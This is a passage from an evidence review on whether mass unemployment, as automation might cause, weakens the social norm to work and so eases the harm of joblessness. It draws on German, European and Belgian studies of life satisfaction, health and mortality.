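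The most serious problem, to my mind a bigger one than all of these, is the old border.

 

East German states had about twice the unemployment of western ones for most of this period, so comparing high- and low-unemployment states largely means comparing East and West. Fixed effects don't remove differences in how much a person's satisfaction falls when they lose a job, and there are reasons to expect East and West Germans to differ in this. Under the communist constitution, East Germans had a right and a duty to work, and nearly all of them had jobs. After reunification, unemployed East Germans could blame the state for failing to provide a job, while West Germans were more likely to blame themselves.

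Chadi (2011), in *Regional Unemployment and Norm-Induced Effects on Life Satisfaction*, used data from 1999 to 2009 to test whether unemployment hurts less where more people are unemployed. With men and women together, the interaction coefficient was −0.010, so unemployment hurt more where there was more of it. For men alone, the coefficient was positive but not significant, and it was no longer positive when Chadi analysed East and West separately. Each half of the country has fewer cases and a narrower range of unemployment rates, and Chadi warns against relying too heavily on these results. Still, a norm effect that depends on comparing East with West may have more to do with German history than with the number of people out of work.

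Finally, German states, like British regions, are a poor proxy for neighbourhoods, since Bavaria alone has about 13 million inhabitants. Oesch and Lipps concede that norms may be local and that they had too few job losses to study smaller areas. The British neighbourhood results and the German state results could therefore both be correct.

### Shame about benefits

Chadi suspected that researchers had been looking for the wrong norm. People may object more to a neighbour living at their expense than to a neighbour being out of work. The two don't always coincide, since some unemployed Germans draw insurance benefits they paid for while working, and the state tops up the wages of some Germans in low-paid jobs.

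So Chadi used separate variables for whether a person was unemployed and whether anyone in the household received tax-funded assistance reserved for people with low incomes. About half of the unemployed lived in such households. Chadi tried three measures of the norm's strength in each state: how many people lived on such assistance, what residents thought about paying for social security, and how many never went to church. The second reflects neighbours' beliefs more closely than any measure in the British studies.

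Receiving assistance hurt less in states where the norm was weaker. It lowered life satisfaction by almost 0.3 points in Bavaria but not at all in Bremen, a poor city-state in the north. But unemployment itself hurt more where more people were unemployed, lowering life satisfaction by about 0.4 points at an unemployment rate of 4 percent and by over 0.6 at 20 percent. Chadi attributes this to worse job prospects. For an unemployed person on assistance, these two regional differences roughly offset each other, which may be why studies with a single interaction coefficient keep getting small and contradictory answers.

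None of the three measures of the norm is very good. Churchgoing in particular differs between German states for reasons that have little to do with benefits. But all three gave a positive result. Chadi left child benefit out of the analysis because nearly every German parent gets it and nobody thinks less of them for it. Insurance benefits carried no detectable stigma either. By the same reasoning, workers displaced by automation would feel less shame about a payment that goes to everyone than about one for which they had to prove they were poor, and this could be true long before most people had stopped working.

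### Job prospects instead of joblessness

The Google DeepMind reviewers cite the 2010 journal article *Boon or Bane?* as their source for the claim that widespread unemployment eases distress, but the article is less encouraging than that. Clark and colleagues reproduced the norm effect for men, then argued that people should be divided by how secure they feel in the job market rather than by whether they have a job.

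The survey asks employed people whether they worry about their jobs, and unemployed people whether finding a suitable one would be easy, difficult or almost impossible. Of the unemployed who expected difficulty, 55 percent were still unemployed a year later, compared with 30 percent of those who thought it would be easy. At the average unemployment rate of about 11 percent, an unemployed man with good prospects is estimated to be only 0.2 points below a man in a secure job. An unemployed man with poor prospects is estimated to be 1.3 points below, although both unemployed men fall short of the work norm.

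Only 5 percent of the unemployed thought a job would be easy to find, so the figure for that group is rough, and these optimists may just have been in a better mood when they answered. People may also judge a man less harshly if he will clearly be back at work soon. Even so, unemployed men who expect to find a job soon are nearly as satisfied as men who have one, which makes it hard to believe that the norm causes most of the harm.

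A rise of ten percentage points in regional unemployment lowered the satisfaction of unemployed men with good prospects by 0.47 points and had no measurable effect on those with poor prospects. Clark and his co-authors still see a social norm here, with men who are likely to stay unemployed taking comfort from unemployment becoming normal. A simpler explanation is that a bad unemployment figure is news to a man who was counting on a job next month, but not to one who already thinks he will never find work. The published version of *Boon or bane?* reports in its abstract that there was no clear pattern for women.

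If hopelessness explains the result, automation might well narrow the wellbeing gap in the same way. More unemployed people would have no hopes that could be disappointed, which few people would describe as adjusting to unemployment.

### What happens to everyone else

A shrinking gap does not mean a shrinking loss, and the 2009 coefficients for men show why. On the stretched scale, they are −0.625 for being unemployed, −0.010 for each percentage point of regional unemployment, and +0.014 for the interaction. Relative to a state with no unemployment, the losses are:

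employed man's loss = 0.010 × rate

unemployed man's loss = 0.625 + 0.010 × rate − 0.014 × rate = 0.625 − 0.004 × rate

The average loss across all men is each group's loss weighted by its share of the workforce. At 20 percent unemployment, that is 0.80 × 0.200 + 0.20 × 0.545, or 0.27.

| Unemployment rate | Employed man's loss | Unemployed man's loss | Gap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
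| 20% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.43 |

At 40 percent unemployment, the gap between employed and unemployed men has nearly gone, and the average man is more than five times as far below his starting point as he was at 5 percent. Doubling the figures roughly gives the loss in ordinary points. Most of the narrowing comes from the employed, who lose 0.35 between the top row and the bottom one, while the unemployed gain 0.14. That gain is doubtful because the 0.004 estimate behind it is not statistically different from zero. Clark and colleagues conclude that nobody benefits from regional unemployment.

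The last row lies far outside the data, since no state had much more than 20 percent unemployment. If we extend the line further, the average loss peaks at about 58 percent unemployment and then falls to 0.23 at 100 percent, slightly less than at 20 percent. Men would then lose less on average if none of them had a job than they did in eastern Germany in 2004. But if the doubtful 0.004 is really zero, the loss at 100 percent is 0.63, more than twice the loss at 20 percent. The data can't show which estimate is right, so the hope that automation would hurt less once not working is normal depends heavily on guesswork.

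Unemployment also hurts people who have jobs, perhaps because they dislike what it does to the place where they live, such as more crime, higher taxes and unhappy neighbours, or perhaps because they fear losing their own jobs. Luechinger, Meier and Stutzer (2008), in *Why Does Unemployment Hurt the Employed?*, separated these explanations by comparing workers in the same region who face different risks of losing their jobs. German public servants with tenure can lose their posts only if a court convicts them of a serious offence. Other public employees have less protection, and private employees have the least.

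The comparison covered West Germany from 1984 to 2004 and controlled for wages, working hours and stable differences between people. Each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered life satisfaction by 0.036 points among private employees and 0.025 among ordinary public employees, but did not lower it among tenured public servants. A rise from the lowest unemployment rate in the sample, about 4 percent, to the highest, about 20 percent, lowered a private employee's life satisfaction by 0.56 points, which is similar to the effect of becoming unemployed. American and European surveys showed the same pattern less precisely.

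Cautious people tend to choose public employment and would presumably have worried more than most in a private firm, so the comparison probably understates the role of fear. It also can't detect harms that spread evenly across the country, such as a rise in federal taxes. Still, the result is clean, and it changes what the German norm effect for men appears to be. If neither unemployed men nor tenured public servants gain or lose as unemployment rises, the gap between them stays the same, and the gap narrows only between unemployed men and workers who fear losing their jobs.

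During a long period of automation, most people who still had work would have reason to fear losing it. Clark and colleagues found that each extra percentage point of unemployment in the German data cut the share of employees who felt secure by 0.75 points. A dependable income for people who lose their jobs might reduce that fear, and with it a large part of the average loss in the table.

### Whether people get used to it

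There is little sign that people adapt to their own unemployment over time, a possibility related to the norm effect. Clark found little adaptation in European panels from the 1990s, and the German data show a similar pattern. Oesch and Lipps found that men were 0.66 points less satisfied in their first year of unemployment than in stable work, and 0.53 points less satisfied in later years. For women the figures were 0.54 and 0.47, a difference that could be due to chance.

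Even the men's small improvement is partly artificial, because the calculation holds household income constant, when in reality benefits fall and savings run out. Among all the unemployed Germans in the survey, those who had been out of work for more than a year were the least satisfied, though this is partly because more cheerful people find jobs sooner.

Unemployment doesn't get easier with repetition either. For men, a second period was about 0.1 points worse than the first and a third slightly worse again, after which the effect levelled off. Oesch and Lipps cautiously conclude that repetition makes no real difference. The wish to work also seems to persist. They cite a Swedish survey in which 66 percent of the long-term unemployed said they would go on working after a big lottery win, compared with 63 percent of people who had been unemployed for less time. But all of these people lived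 in a country where most adults had a job.

### Good days and bad verdicts

In a 2010 German study by Andreas Knabe and colleagues, unemployed people rated their lives badly but felt about as good from hour to hour as employed people. If empty days caused the low ratings, those days should have felt worse.

An unemployed person who enjoys his afternoon but still thinks his life is going badly is comparing his life with something, perhaps his neighbours' lives, his own plans or the life he had two years ago. If other people lost their jobs too, that by itself would change only the comparison with his neighbours.

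Friehe and Pfeifer, two German economists, cite 2017 research by von Scheve and colleagues, which found that most emotions soon returned to their earlier level after job loss, but sadness did not. Friehe and Pfeifer's own study, *Unemployment's Life-Satisfaction Cost and Loneliness* (2025), examines how much of the harm from unemployment comes from isolation. It uses almost 23,000 answers from the German panel in 2013 and 2017, when the survey included questions about how often people missed company, felt left out or felt isolated.

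Friehe and Pfeifer found that unemployed people were 0.64 points less satisfied with their lives than employed people with similar income, health, personality and number of friends. When they also allowed for loneliness, the difference fell to 0.51, so loneliness accounts for about 20 percent of it. Among graduates the share was 25 percent, and unemployment went with a larger drop in satisfaction, 0.80 points compared with 0.51 for everyone else. An earlier study they cite attributed about 38 percent of the drop in satisfaction from unemployment to household income and satisfaction with one's finances. These shares can overlap, since people who are short of money go out less.

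Friehe and Pfeifer's data offer the most recent German test of the norm effect. In states with more unemployment, the unemployed were less lonely relative to the employed, but no more satisfied with their lives. Friehe and Pfeifer don't claim to have shown cause and effect. Lonely people may be more likely to lose their jobs, and unhappy people may feel lonelier than others with the same social contact.

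These results are consistent. If loneliness explains a fifth of the harm, even a one-third cut in the extra loneliness of the unemployed would reduce the harm by only about 7 percent, too little to detect in a survey of this size. Having other people around during the day probably helps, but it leaves most of the harm in place. A town could arrange that company without waiting for more people to become unemployed, as a change in the work norm would require.

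### The years after unemployment

The severity of the harm would matter less if it ended with the next job or with retirement. Clark and Lepinteur (2026), in *The Wider Well-Being Consequences of Own and Others' Unemployment*, review the research on scarring and conclude that people remain less satisfied for many years after they return to work. They think the fear of losing another job may be one reason. Fear of job loss may also be how one person's unemployment affects other people, which fits the results for public and private employees.

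The same two economists had already studied the lasting effects of unemployment on retired people in *I Can't Forget about U* (2024). They used a survey of nearly 48,000 retired people over 65 in 29 European countries, which scores quality of life from 12 to 48 with questions such as whether people look forward to each day. Those who had once been unemployed for six months or more scored about one point (0.16 standard deviations) lower than those who hadn't. After adjusting for current income, chronic illness and whether they lived with a partner, the gap was still 0.14 standard deviations, roughly the same as the effect of having no partner at home. The gap was largest for people who had been unemployed between the ages of 30 and 50, and it was larger for men and better-educated people than for others.

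The effect is small, one point on a 36-point range, but any effect at this age is remarkable. Nobody expects a 74-year-old to have a job, so these people had long since stopped falling short of the work norm. Yet unemployment from decades earlier still showed in their answers.

Being unemployed alongside many others doesn't seem to have spared people the later effects. Clark and Lepinteur found no significant differences between the 29 countries, despite their very different job markets, but each country had so few formerly unemployed people that they could easily have missed some. They also predicted each person's unemployment from that of people of the same sex, education and country who were born within two years of them. Higher predicted unemployment still went with a lower quality of life in retirement. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a generation that faced a bad job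 market will often also have had worse jobs and lower pay, and the method counts the effects of those as effects of unemployment.

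## Across countries: does widespread joblessness weaken the duty to work and protect health?

An unemployment rate alone can't show whether the norm of working has weakened, because people without jobs may still believe in work, as the jobless families in Glasgow and Middlesbrough did.

In *The Social Norm to Work and the Well-Being*, Roex and Rözer (2017) use the social theorist Jon Elster's distinction between personal and social norms. A strict standard that someone holds herself to is a personal norm, and it becomes a social norm only when she applies it to other people. So for a weaker social norm to reduce the harm of mass automation, spreading joblessness has to lower what people expect of one another, and those lower expectations have to make joblessness hurt less. There is fair evidence that lower expectations help, but very little evidence that joblessness lowers them.

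### How a work norm could collapse

*Social Norms and Economic Incentives in the Welfare State* (Lindbeck, Nyberg and Weibull, 1999) models how the norm of working might weaken. It assumes that living off one's own work is a social norm, and that people feel it more intensely the more others live by it. Each person in the model decides whether to work or live on public benefits, and votes on how large the benefits should be.

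A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows what follows. Leave out the voting and keep pay and benefits fixed. Each person compares the private advantage of living on benefits (more free time, less income) with the stigma of doing so, and stops working if the advantage is larger. The stigma depends on everyone else:

stigma = 10 × share of people who work

In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, ten have an advantage of 12, perhaps because they earn very little, and will always choose benefits. Thirty would rather work even without the stigma. The other sixty have advantages spread evenly between 4 and 8, so their choice depends on the stigma.

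If ten people are on benefits, the stigma is 9. That is too much for anyone in the group of sixty, so the number stays at ten. Suppose a slump puts fifty people on benefits and then ends, so that everyone can have a job again. The stigma has dropped to 5, low enough that 45 of the sixty prefer benefits. Together with the ten who always do, 55 people stay out of work. That lowers the stigma to 4.5, so a few more choose benefits, and the number climbs until it reaches seventy.

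| On benefits after the slump | Stigma | Number who then prefer benefits | Where the number settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 7 | 25 | 10 |
| 40 | 6 | 40 | 40, but any nudge sends it to 10 or 70 |
| 50 | 5 | 55 | 70 |
| 70 | 3 | 70 | 70 |

The same society, with the same wages and benefits, can therefore settle with ten people on benefits or with seventy. If the stigma were fixed, the society could settle at only one number. An earlier version of the model, *Social Norms, the Welfare State, and Voting* (1996), makes the general point that the norm can produce several equilibria, which economic incentives alone do not.

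In *Social Norms and Welfare State Dynamics* (2003), the same economists let the norm adjust with a delay and showed that a temporary change in unemployment could have a lasting effect on the number of people on benefits. The length of a slump then matters as well as its depth. Having fifty people out of work might barely weaken the stigma after two years but would probably weaken it noticeably after twenty.

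The model assumes that stigma falls as more people live on benefits, which is what needs to be shown. Because of that assumption, each person on benefits bears a stigma of 3 instead of 9 in the state with seventy people on benefits. This is the most exact form of the hopeful inference that joblessness from automation would hurt less once it is common, but it isn't evidence for it.

The model also treats not working as a choice. In the example, thirty people would rather have a job even with no stigma, so automation that took their jobs would leave them worse off however tolerant their neighbours became. Someone also has to pay for the benefits. The 2003 paper finds that voters choose less generous benefits if the norm weakens as the number of recipients grows, so a society could lose the stigma and end up with smaller payments. Machines might produce enough to pay for everyone, but voters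 would still have to agree to share it.

### Asking people what they expect of others

Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive (2004) tried to measure the norm itself by using Swiss votes on cutting unemployment benefits. They treated strong local support for cuts as a sign of a strong norm to work, and found that unemployed people in such places were less satisfied with their lives but found work sooner. A vote reflects an opinion, so it is a better measure of the norm than an unemployment rate. But people can also vote for cuts because they dislike taxes, and Roex and Rözer point out that support for cuts may partly reflect the state of the economy.

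In a 2016 study of 45 countries, Stam and colleagues used each country's average work ethic instead. They measured it by whether people agreed with five statements, such as that work is a duty towards society and that people who don't work turn lazy. As Roex and Rözer describe the results, the unemployed were no worse off in countries with a strong work ethic, but disabled men without jobs were. Stam and colleagues suspected hidden unemployment, because a man who loses his job where unemployment is shameful may call himself disabled or retired, and so not be counted as unemployed.

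Roex and Rözer think the work ethic is the wrong thing to measure, because much of it is about what people demand of themselves. They used a question from two long-running international surveys, which asks people to place themselves between two statements. One is that the unemployed should have to take any available job or lose their benefits, and the other is that they should have the right to refuse a job they do not want. A country's average answer, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the strictest, is its norm score. The data cover 48 countries between 1990 and 2009 and about 143,000 people of working age. For men, the fitted line for wellbeing, on a 0-to-9 scale that averages happiness and life satisfaction, is roughly:

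wellbeing gap = 0.32 − 0.185 × norm score

At the lowest score, Estonia's 4.24 in 1990, unemployed men are an estimated 0.46 points below men in full-time work. At the highest and strictest score, Slovenia's 7.93 in 1992, the gap is 1.15 points, more than twice as large. The gap would close at a score of about 1.7, though this estimate is rough and no country scored close to it. A score that low would require nearly everyone to agree that an unemployed person may turn down any job. For women, the interaction coefficient was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

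A second survey, covering 31 European countries, distinguished people who had been unemployed for more than two years from the rest. A strict norm made no difference to men who had been unemployed for less time. For long-term unemployed men, each extra point on the norm score widened the gap by 0.28 points, or by 0.62 after adjusting for how generous benefits were. This makes sense if neighbours give a man some time to find a new job before they start to doubt him. The results for women were less consistent. In the simpler model, a strict norm hurt women who had recently lost a job but not the long-term unemployed. With benefits included, it hurt both groups.

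Unemployed people who thought the unemployed should take any job seemed no unhappier than those who thought they could refuse. If a person's own opinion makes no difference, the harm comes from other people's disapproval, and it could ease as soon as others changed their minds, without waiting for a new generation. But the question asks what the unemployed in general should do, not how much a person's own job matters to them. That does seem to make a difference, since a 2006 meta-analysis by Paul and Moser found that unemployed people with a strong commitment to work had worse mental health.

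Homemakers and retired people were not clearly worse off where the norm of working was strict, which contradicts Stam's finding that strict norms also harm people other than the unemployed. Having a recognised reason for not working seems to help.

These are the best measurements of the norm available, but they have weaknesses. Both extreme scores come from countries leaving communism, where much else was changing. The whole measure rests on one question, which is about benefit rules as much as about work. Countries where voters want the unemployed to take any job probably also have job centres that make them do it, so some of the harm may come from pressure from officials rather than from neighbours. In one check on the European data, the result for the long-term unemployed was no longer statistically significant, which Roex and Rözer attribute to the small number of countries.

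### Whether approval of work falls when joblessness lasts

If joblessness weakens the norm, norm scores should be lower where unemployment is higher. Across countries and years, they are slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.26. People in high-unemployment countries are somewhat less inclined to say that the unemployed must take any job. But they are somewhat more inclined to say that work is a duty and that idleness makes people lazy, and the correlation between this work ethic and unemployment is +0.30.

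Neither number is good evidence of how unemployment affects opinion, because national wealth could produce both. Richer countries in these data have stricter norm scores and a weaker work ethic, and they tend to have less unemployment. If we take the −0.26 at face value anyway, ten extra percentage points of unemployment go with a norm score about 0.4 points lower, given how widely both measures vary in the data. At 0.185 per point, that would shrink the gap for unemployed men by about 0.07 points out of roughly 0.8, or 9 percent. This is somewhat less than the British neighbourhood study found for an equal rise in joblessness. Even with the largest estimate, for long-term unemployed men, the gap would shrink by only a quarter of a point out of about one.

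A proper test would track opinion on the duty to work in one country through a long period of high unemployment. Spain, Greece and South Africa have all had enough unemployment for such a test, but researchers have studied how the unemployed there feel, not what others expect of them. According to a 2007 study by Nattavudh Powdthavee, unemployment in South Africa did less harm to wellbeing in areas where more people were unemployed. That finding is consistent with a weaker norm, but equally consistent with every other explanation of the British results.

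The Greek evidence counts more strongly against the norm effect. Heggebø and Elstad (2018), in *Is it Easier to Be Unemployed*, cite a study by Nick Drydakis which found that unemployment did more harm to health in Greece when it was common. *Mental health outcomes in times of economic recession*, a review, describes an Italian study in which the health gap between workers and the unemployed widened after the recession began. If the norm weakened in these countries, something else outweighed any benefit to health. The norm may also need more than a few years to change, as the Swedish model with a delay would predict.

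In *Understanding Unemployment Normalization*, Houssemand, Thill and Pignault (2020) asked 1,038 jobseekers at employment offices in Luxembourg and the neighbouring French region of Lorraine whether they saw unemployment as normal. Unemployment was about 6 percent in Luxembourg, where it was a fairly recent problem, and above 10 percent in Lorraine, where it had been a problem for decades. Yet people in Lorraine were no more likely to agree, for example, that unemployment is now an inevitable stage in life. People who had been unemployed before were more likely to agree than those unemployed for the first time, so personal history seems to have mattered more than the region's.

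Seeing unemployment as normal didn't help much either. Its correlation with mental health problems on the GHQ-12 was −0.115, accounting for little more than 1 percent of the differences in mental health between people. People who blamed outside circumstances such as the economic crisis tended to have worse mental health (+0.27), which doesn't fit well with the idea that people feel better when they have a good excuse. This may only be because people who had been out of work longer blamed the economy more and also felt worse about being unemployed. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show whether that is the reason.

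The result is limited as evidence about automation because the phrase "an inevitable stage in life" describes something temporary. A person can regard a year between jobs as normal and still be horrified at never having another job.

### What the pooled studies tested

Two meta-analyses seem to disagree on this, but they asked different questions. McKee-Ryan and colleagues, in *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), pooled 104 studies and found that the harm to mental health did not vary with the unemployment rate at the time or the level of benefits, but did vary with how long people had been unemployed. Among the unemployed, mental health depended more on how central work was to a person's life, and on resources such as money, friends and a structured day, than on education or age.

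In *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing*, Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022) pooled 29 studies that followed people over time. They sorted the countries into two groups by the strength of the norm to work, using Roex and Rözer's scores, instead of comparing unemployment rates. On average, unemployed people's wellbeing was 0.32 standard deviations below employed people's. Gedikli and colleagues conclude that unemployment does more harm where the norm is strong.

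Their numbers give that conclusion little support. The gap was nearly the same in the strong-norm countries (0.22 standard deviations) as in the others (0.20). It rises to 1.25 in the strong-norm countries only when they leave out one study that supplied about four fifths of the people in that group. The six remaining samples vary so much that the range they would expect for a further study runs from a huge harm to a modest benefit. A gap of 1.25 is also about four times the overall average, which is itself a reason for suspicion. When they used the norm scores directly instead of dividing countries into groups, they found no significant relationship between the scores and the gap.

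The grouping is fragile because the countries' scores barely differ. The dividing line was 6.35, so Germany, at about 6.5, counts as a strong-norm country and the United States, at about 6.2, as a weak-norm one. Yet Roex and Rözer name the United States as an example of a strong norm.

The null result of 2005 isn't strong evidence either, because its comparisons between countries rested on few studies, as Gedikli and colleagues note. They also suggest that high unemployment after 2008 may have made being out of work seem more normal, which might explain why their average effect is smaller than the 0.60 in an older meta-analysis. But studies with more recent data did not find systematically smaller effects, and the older meta-analysis relied more on one-off surveys, which tend to give larger effects. Neither pooled analysis shows that widespread unemployment makes unemployment easier to bear,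 and neither is precise enough to rule out an effect as modest as the one seen in Britain.

### Health where few people work

Health is a useful check on reported life satisfaction, because people who say they are satisfied may only have lowered their expectations. The Great Recession after 2008 let researchers compare countries with very different unemployment rates.

Heggebø and Elstad used surveys from 25 European countries between 2010 and 2013, in which people rated their own health on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. In the eight countries with the most unemployment, all above 10 percent, unemployed people rated their health 0.16 points lower than comparable employed people did. In the five countries with the least unemployment, all at 5 percent or below, the difference was 0.39 points. Taken alone, the smaller difference where unemployment was high looks like a strong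 norm effect.

But a slump also adds healthier people to the unemployed. A fixed-effects model should remove the pattern if this changing mix produces it, but not if relief from stigma does. The pattern almost disappeared, with a harm of 0.04 points in the high-unemployment countries and 0.06 in the low-unemployment ones. Without Norway, where the estimate was unusually large, the harm was smaller in the low-unemployment countries.

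Another comparison supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among unemployed people matched with similar people in work, the harm was clearly smaller in countries with more unemployment. The pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant among people who had only just become unemployed, a group that leaves out many who had lost jobs because they were ill. In Spain and France, which had data by region, the unemployed were no healthier where more people were out of work. But even the Spanish region with the least unemployment had a rate of nearly 14 percent, so these regions can't show what happens when unemployment rises from very low to high.

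The fixed-effects test uses only people who gained or lost a job during the few years of the survey, so it leaves out anyone who was unemployed throughout. Roex and Rözer found that the norm matters most for the long-term unemployed. The test is good evidence that the recently unemployed are not much protected by having many other people out of work, but it can't show whether the long-term unemployed are.

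Counting only jobseekers is another limitation. *Regional employment and individual worklessness during the Great Recession* (Niedzwiedz, Thomson and colleagues, 2020) counted everyone without paid work as workless, including students, homemakers and disabled people. It covered about 22,000 people in 163 regions of 16 European countries. The difference in depression between workless and employed people was smaller in regions where a smaller share of working-age residents had a job.

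Their coefficients imply that the workless are about 1.95 times as likely to be depressed as the employed in a region where 75 percent of people have jobs, and about 1.5 times as likely where 60 percent do. The gap is narrower in the second region because the risk of depression there is about 46 percent higher for the employed but only about 12 percent higher for the workless. The two groups would be equally likely to be depressed where about 38 percent of people had jobs, but the employed would then have more than two and a half times the risk they had at 75 percent.

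That last figure is a long extrapolation, since even Spain, the worst-hit of the 16 countries, still had 55 percent of its working-age people in jobs in 2013. A slump is also a bad guide to a future in which machines keep output high. The data cover only one point in time, and regions with few jobs have other troubles that may depress people. People who were permanently sick or disabled were at greater risk of depression where more people worked, unlike the unemployed, the retired and homemakers. Being ill may be lonelier when everyone else is at work, so disabled people might benefit from lower employment even if the other groups did not.

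### Deaths

Mortality is the most objective evidence in this debate because it doesn't depend on how people interpret a survey question. *Employment status and mortality* (De Moortel, Hagedoorn and colleagues, 2018) linked the 2001 Belgian census to all deaths over the following ten years. The study included only people aged 30 to 59 who had said they were in good health, to reduce the chance that they had lost their jobs because of illness. That left about 2.5 million people and 53,000 deaths. The researchers divided the country into 68 districts and ranked them by unemployment.

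Unemployed men died at 1.87 times the rate of employed men in the quarter of districts with the least unemployment, and at 1.62 times the rate in the quarter with the most. For women the ratios were 1.63 and 1.40. De Moortel and her co-authors read this as support for the norm effect. The rates behind the ratios look less encouraging. Here they are with the death rate of employed people in the highest-unemployment districts set at 1.00 for each sex:

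| | Men, least unemployment | Men, most unemployment | Women, least unemployment | Women, most unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Unemployed | 1.36 | 1.62 | 1.36 | 1.40 |
| Ratio | 1.87 | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.40 |
| Difference | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Unemployed men were more likely to die in the high-unemployment districts than in the low-unemployment ones. The ratio of their death rate to that of employed men was smaller where unemployment was high only because employed men died more often there too. The difference between the two rates was the same in both kinds of district. For women, the difference was somewhat smaller where unemployment was high, although unemployed women died about as often in both.

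The pattern is also weak. For men it falls just short of statistical significance, and it doesn't rise or fall steadily from one quarter of the districts to the next. People with hidden risks, such as heavy drinkers, may make up a larger share of the unemployed where jobs are plentiful, and limiting the sample to people who say they are healthy doesn't exclude them.

De Moortel and colleagues also compared people by education, which is relevant here because AI threatens office jobs as well as manual ones. Unemployed male graduates died at almost twice the rate of employed ones, while unemployed men with only primary schooling died at 1.55 times the rate of their employed counterparts. Graduates started from a lower death rate, however, and unemployed graduates were still less likely to die than unemployed men with little schooling. The researchers suggest that people suffer extra stress when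 they fail to get the life they expected from their education.

It also concludes that graduates, unlike people with less schooling, gain nothing from living among other unemployed people, but the figures don't support this. Among male graduates, the ratio fell from 2.39 in low-unemployment districts to 1.87 in high-unemployment ones, a larger fall than in any other group of men. That fall may be due to chance, because few unemployed graduates died. But the differences between the groups may also be due to chance, as they were not statistically significant.

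Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Finland in the early 1990s, the link between unemployment and death weakened as a severe recession put more people out of work. A change in the mix of unemployed people would produce this pattern. Studies that follow people from the loss of a job tend to find the reverse. Noelke and Beckfield's 2014 study, described by Heggebø and Elstad, found that older Americans who lost their jobs in a recession were more likely to die afterwards, while those who lost them in a boom were not. Browning and Heinesen's study of Danish plant closures, cited by Chan and colleagues, similarly found a larger rise in deaths where local unemployment was high.

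The Danish result deserves the most weight because it comes from plant closures, where a change in who is unemployed can't easily explain it. Unlike many Americans, Danes keep their health cover when they lose their jobs, so lost cover isn't the explanation either. The most likely reason is that a laid-off worker in a depressed area has less chance of finding another job. Workers displaced by automation would be in a similar position at first, because they would have been healthy enough to work and would be looking for jobs alongside everyone else who had just lost one.

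## Retirement in Europe: unemployed men who reach pension age

In most of the studies so far, whatever weakened the expectation to work also made jobs harder to find. Retirement weakens the expectation without making jobs harder to find. An unemployed man of 61 who becomes a pensioner still has no job and spends his days much as before, but people no longer expect him to look for work. If the work norm causes much of the harm of unemployment, he should feel better once he retires.

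### Germans who went from unemployment to a pension

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed people who reach pension age feel better. It used the German Socio-Economic Panel, the survey that produced the conflicting results on German states. The fullest account is in their 2011 working paper, which follows about 2,800 people who retired between 1984 and 2009. All were at least 50 and said they did not intend to work again. Nearly 700 had been unemployed for two years or more, and the rest had come straight from a job.

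On a scale from 0 to 10, the average life satisfaction of the unemployed rose from 6.12 to 6.47 when they retired and stayed near that level for years. Among people who retired from a job, it barely changed, from 7.17 to 7.16. The journalist Catherine Rampell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), described the gain among the unemployed as about twice what newlyweds report. About 43 percent of the unemployed became more satisfied when they retired, but 27 percent became less satisfied. Among the workers, about 31 percent became more satisfied and 31 percent less.

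Hetschko and colleagues explain the result with a theory that Akerlof, whose earlier model Clark had borrowed, developed with the economist Rachel Kranton. People place themselves in social categories, each with its own rules, and part of their wellbeing depends on keeping those rules. For work and retirement, the theory amounts to this:

identity(working age, has a job) = identity(retired, no job) > identity(working age, no job)

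An unemployed person's wellbeing rises when he retires because he is no longer breaking the social norm that he should work. A worker who retires was already following the norm, so this part of his wellbeing stays the same. In Clark's formula, the shame of unemployment shrinks a little with each neighbour who stops working, but here retirement removes it all at once, even if everyone else in the street still has a job.

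Retirement brings no timetable, colleagues or shared purpose, so of Jahoda's latent functions it can restore only status. This counts against Said's view that idleness causes the harm. Money also explains little of the gain. Household income rose by 6 percent on average when the unemployed retired, but unemployed men with no earlier spell of unemployment still gained 0.41 points more than men retiring from jobs, after controls for income, health and family circumstances. For women the difference was 0.03, although women who had also been unemployed earlier in life did gain.

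The end of job search may help a little. People who had looked for work in the month before they retired gained 0.43 points more than others, though this estimate is rough. But the men's gain of 0.41 points applies to those who had not been looking. For much of this period, German law also let unemployed people over 58 draw benefits without having to accept job offers, but this exemption from job search was apparently not enough to make them feel like pensioners.

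Hetschko and colleagues concluded that failing to meet the norm was "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. In a summary for VoxEU, they attributed only the major portion of it to lost identity. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because a pension differs from unemployment benefit in more than its amount. Many of these people had lived on means-tested benefits, and Chadi's results suggest that people feel ashamed of receiving such benefits, apart from any shame about being unemployed. A pension also continues without further proof of need. Controlling for household income doesn't remove either difference.

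Some of the gain in satisfaction at retirement may not be recovery from unemployment. Among 258 people who still had a job three years before they retired, satisfaction averaged 6.31 in that job, 6.25 in the two years of unemployment that followed, and 6.61 in retirement, higher than when they were working. They may have seen the dismissal coming and already been unhappy, or they may simply have liked being retired.

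When Hetschko and colleagues compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, they also found no lasting harm from the last spell of unemployment. Clark and Lepinteur did find a lower quality of life among pensioners who had been unemployed in the past, but the damage was greatest for those out of work between 30 and 50. The German retirees were mostly around 60 when they lost their last job. The age difference may explain the apparent conflict, since a pension may end the shame of being unemployed at 60 without undoing the harm of earlier unemployment.

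### Ten countries with different pension ages

The German retirees gained the label "retired" and a pension at the same time. Van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues (2022), in *Why life gets better after age 50, for some*, studied men who remained unemployed and without a pension while other men their age began to retire.

The revised paper of December 2024 uses interviews from 2004 to 2015 in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The researchers measure depression with the EURO-D scale, which has twelve questions on topics such as sadness, sleep, appetite, guilt and hopes for the future. A person scores one point for each symptom, and four points or more suggest depression. The researchers count a man as unemployed if he works less than ten hours a week and receives neither a pension nor disability benefit. They do not ask whether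 he is looking for a job, so some of these men would usually be classed as out of the labour force.

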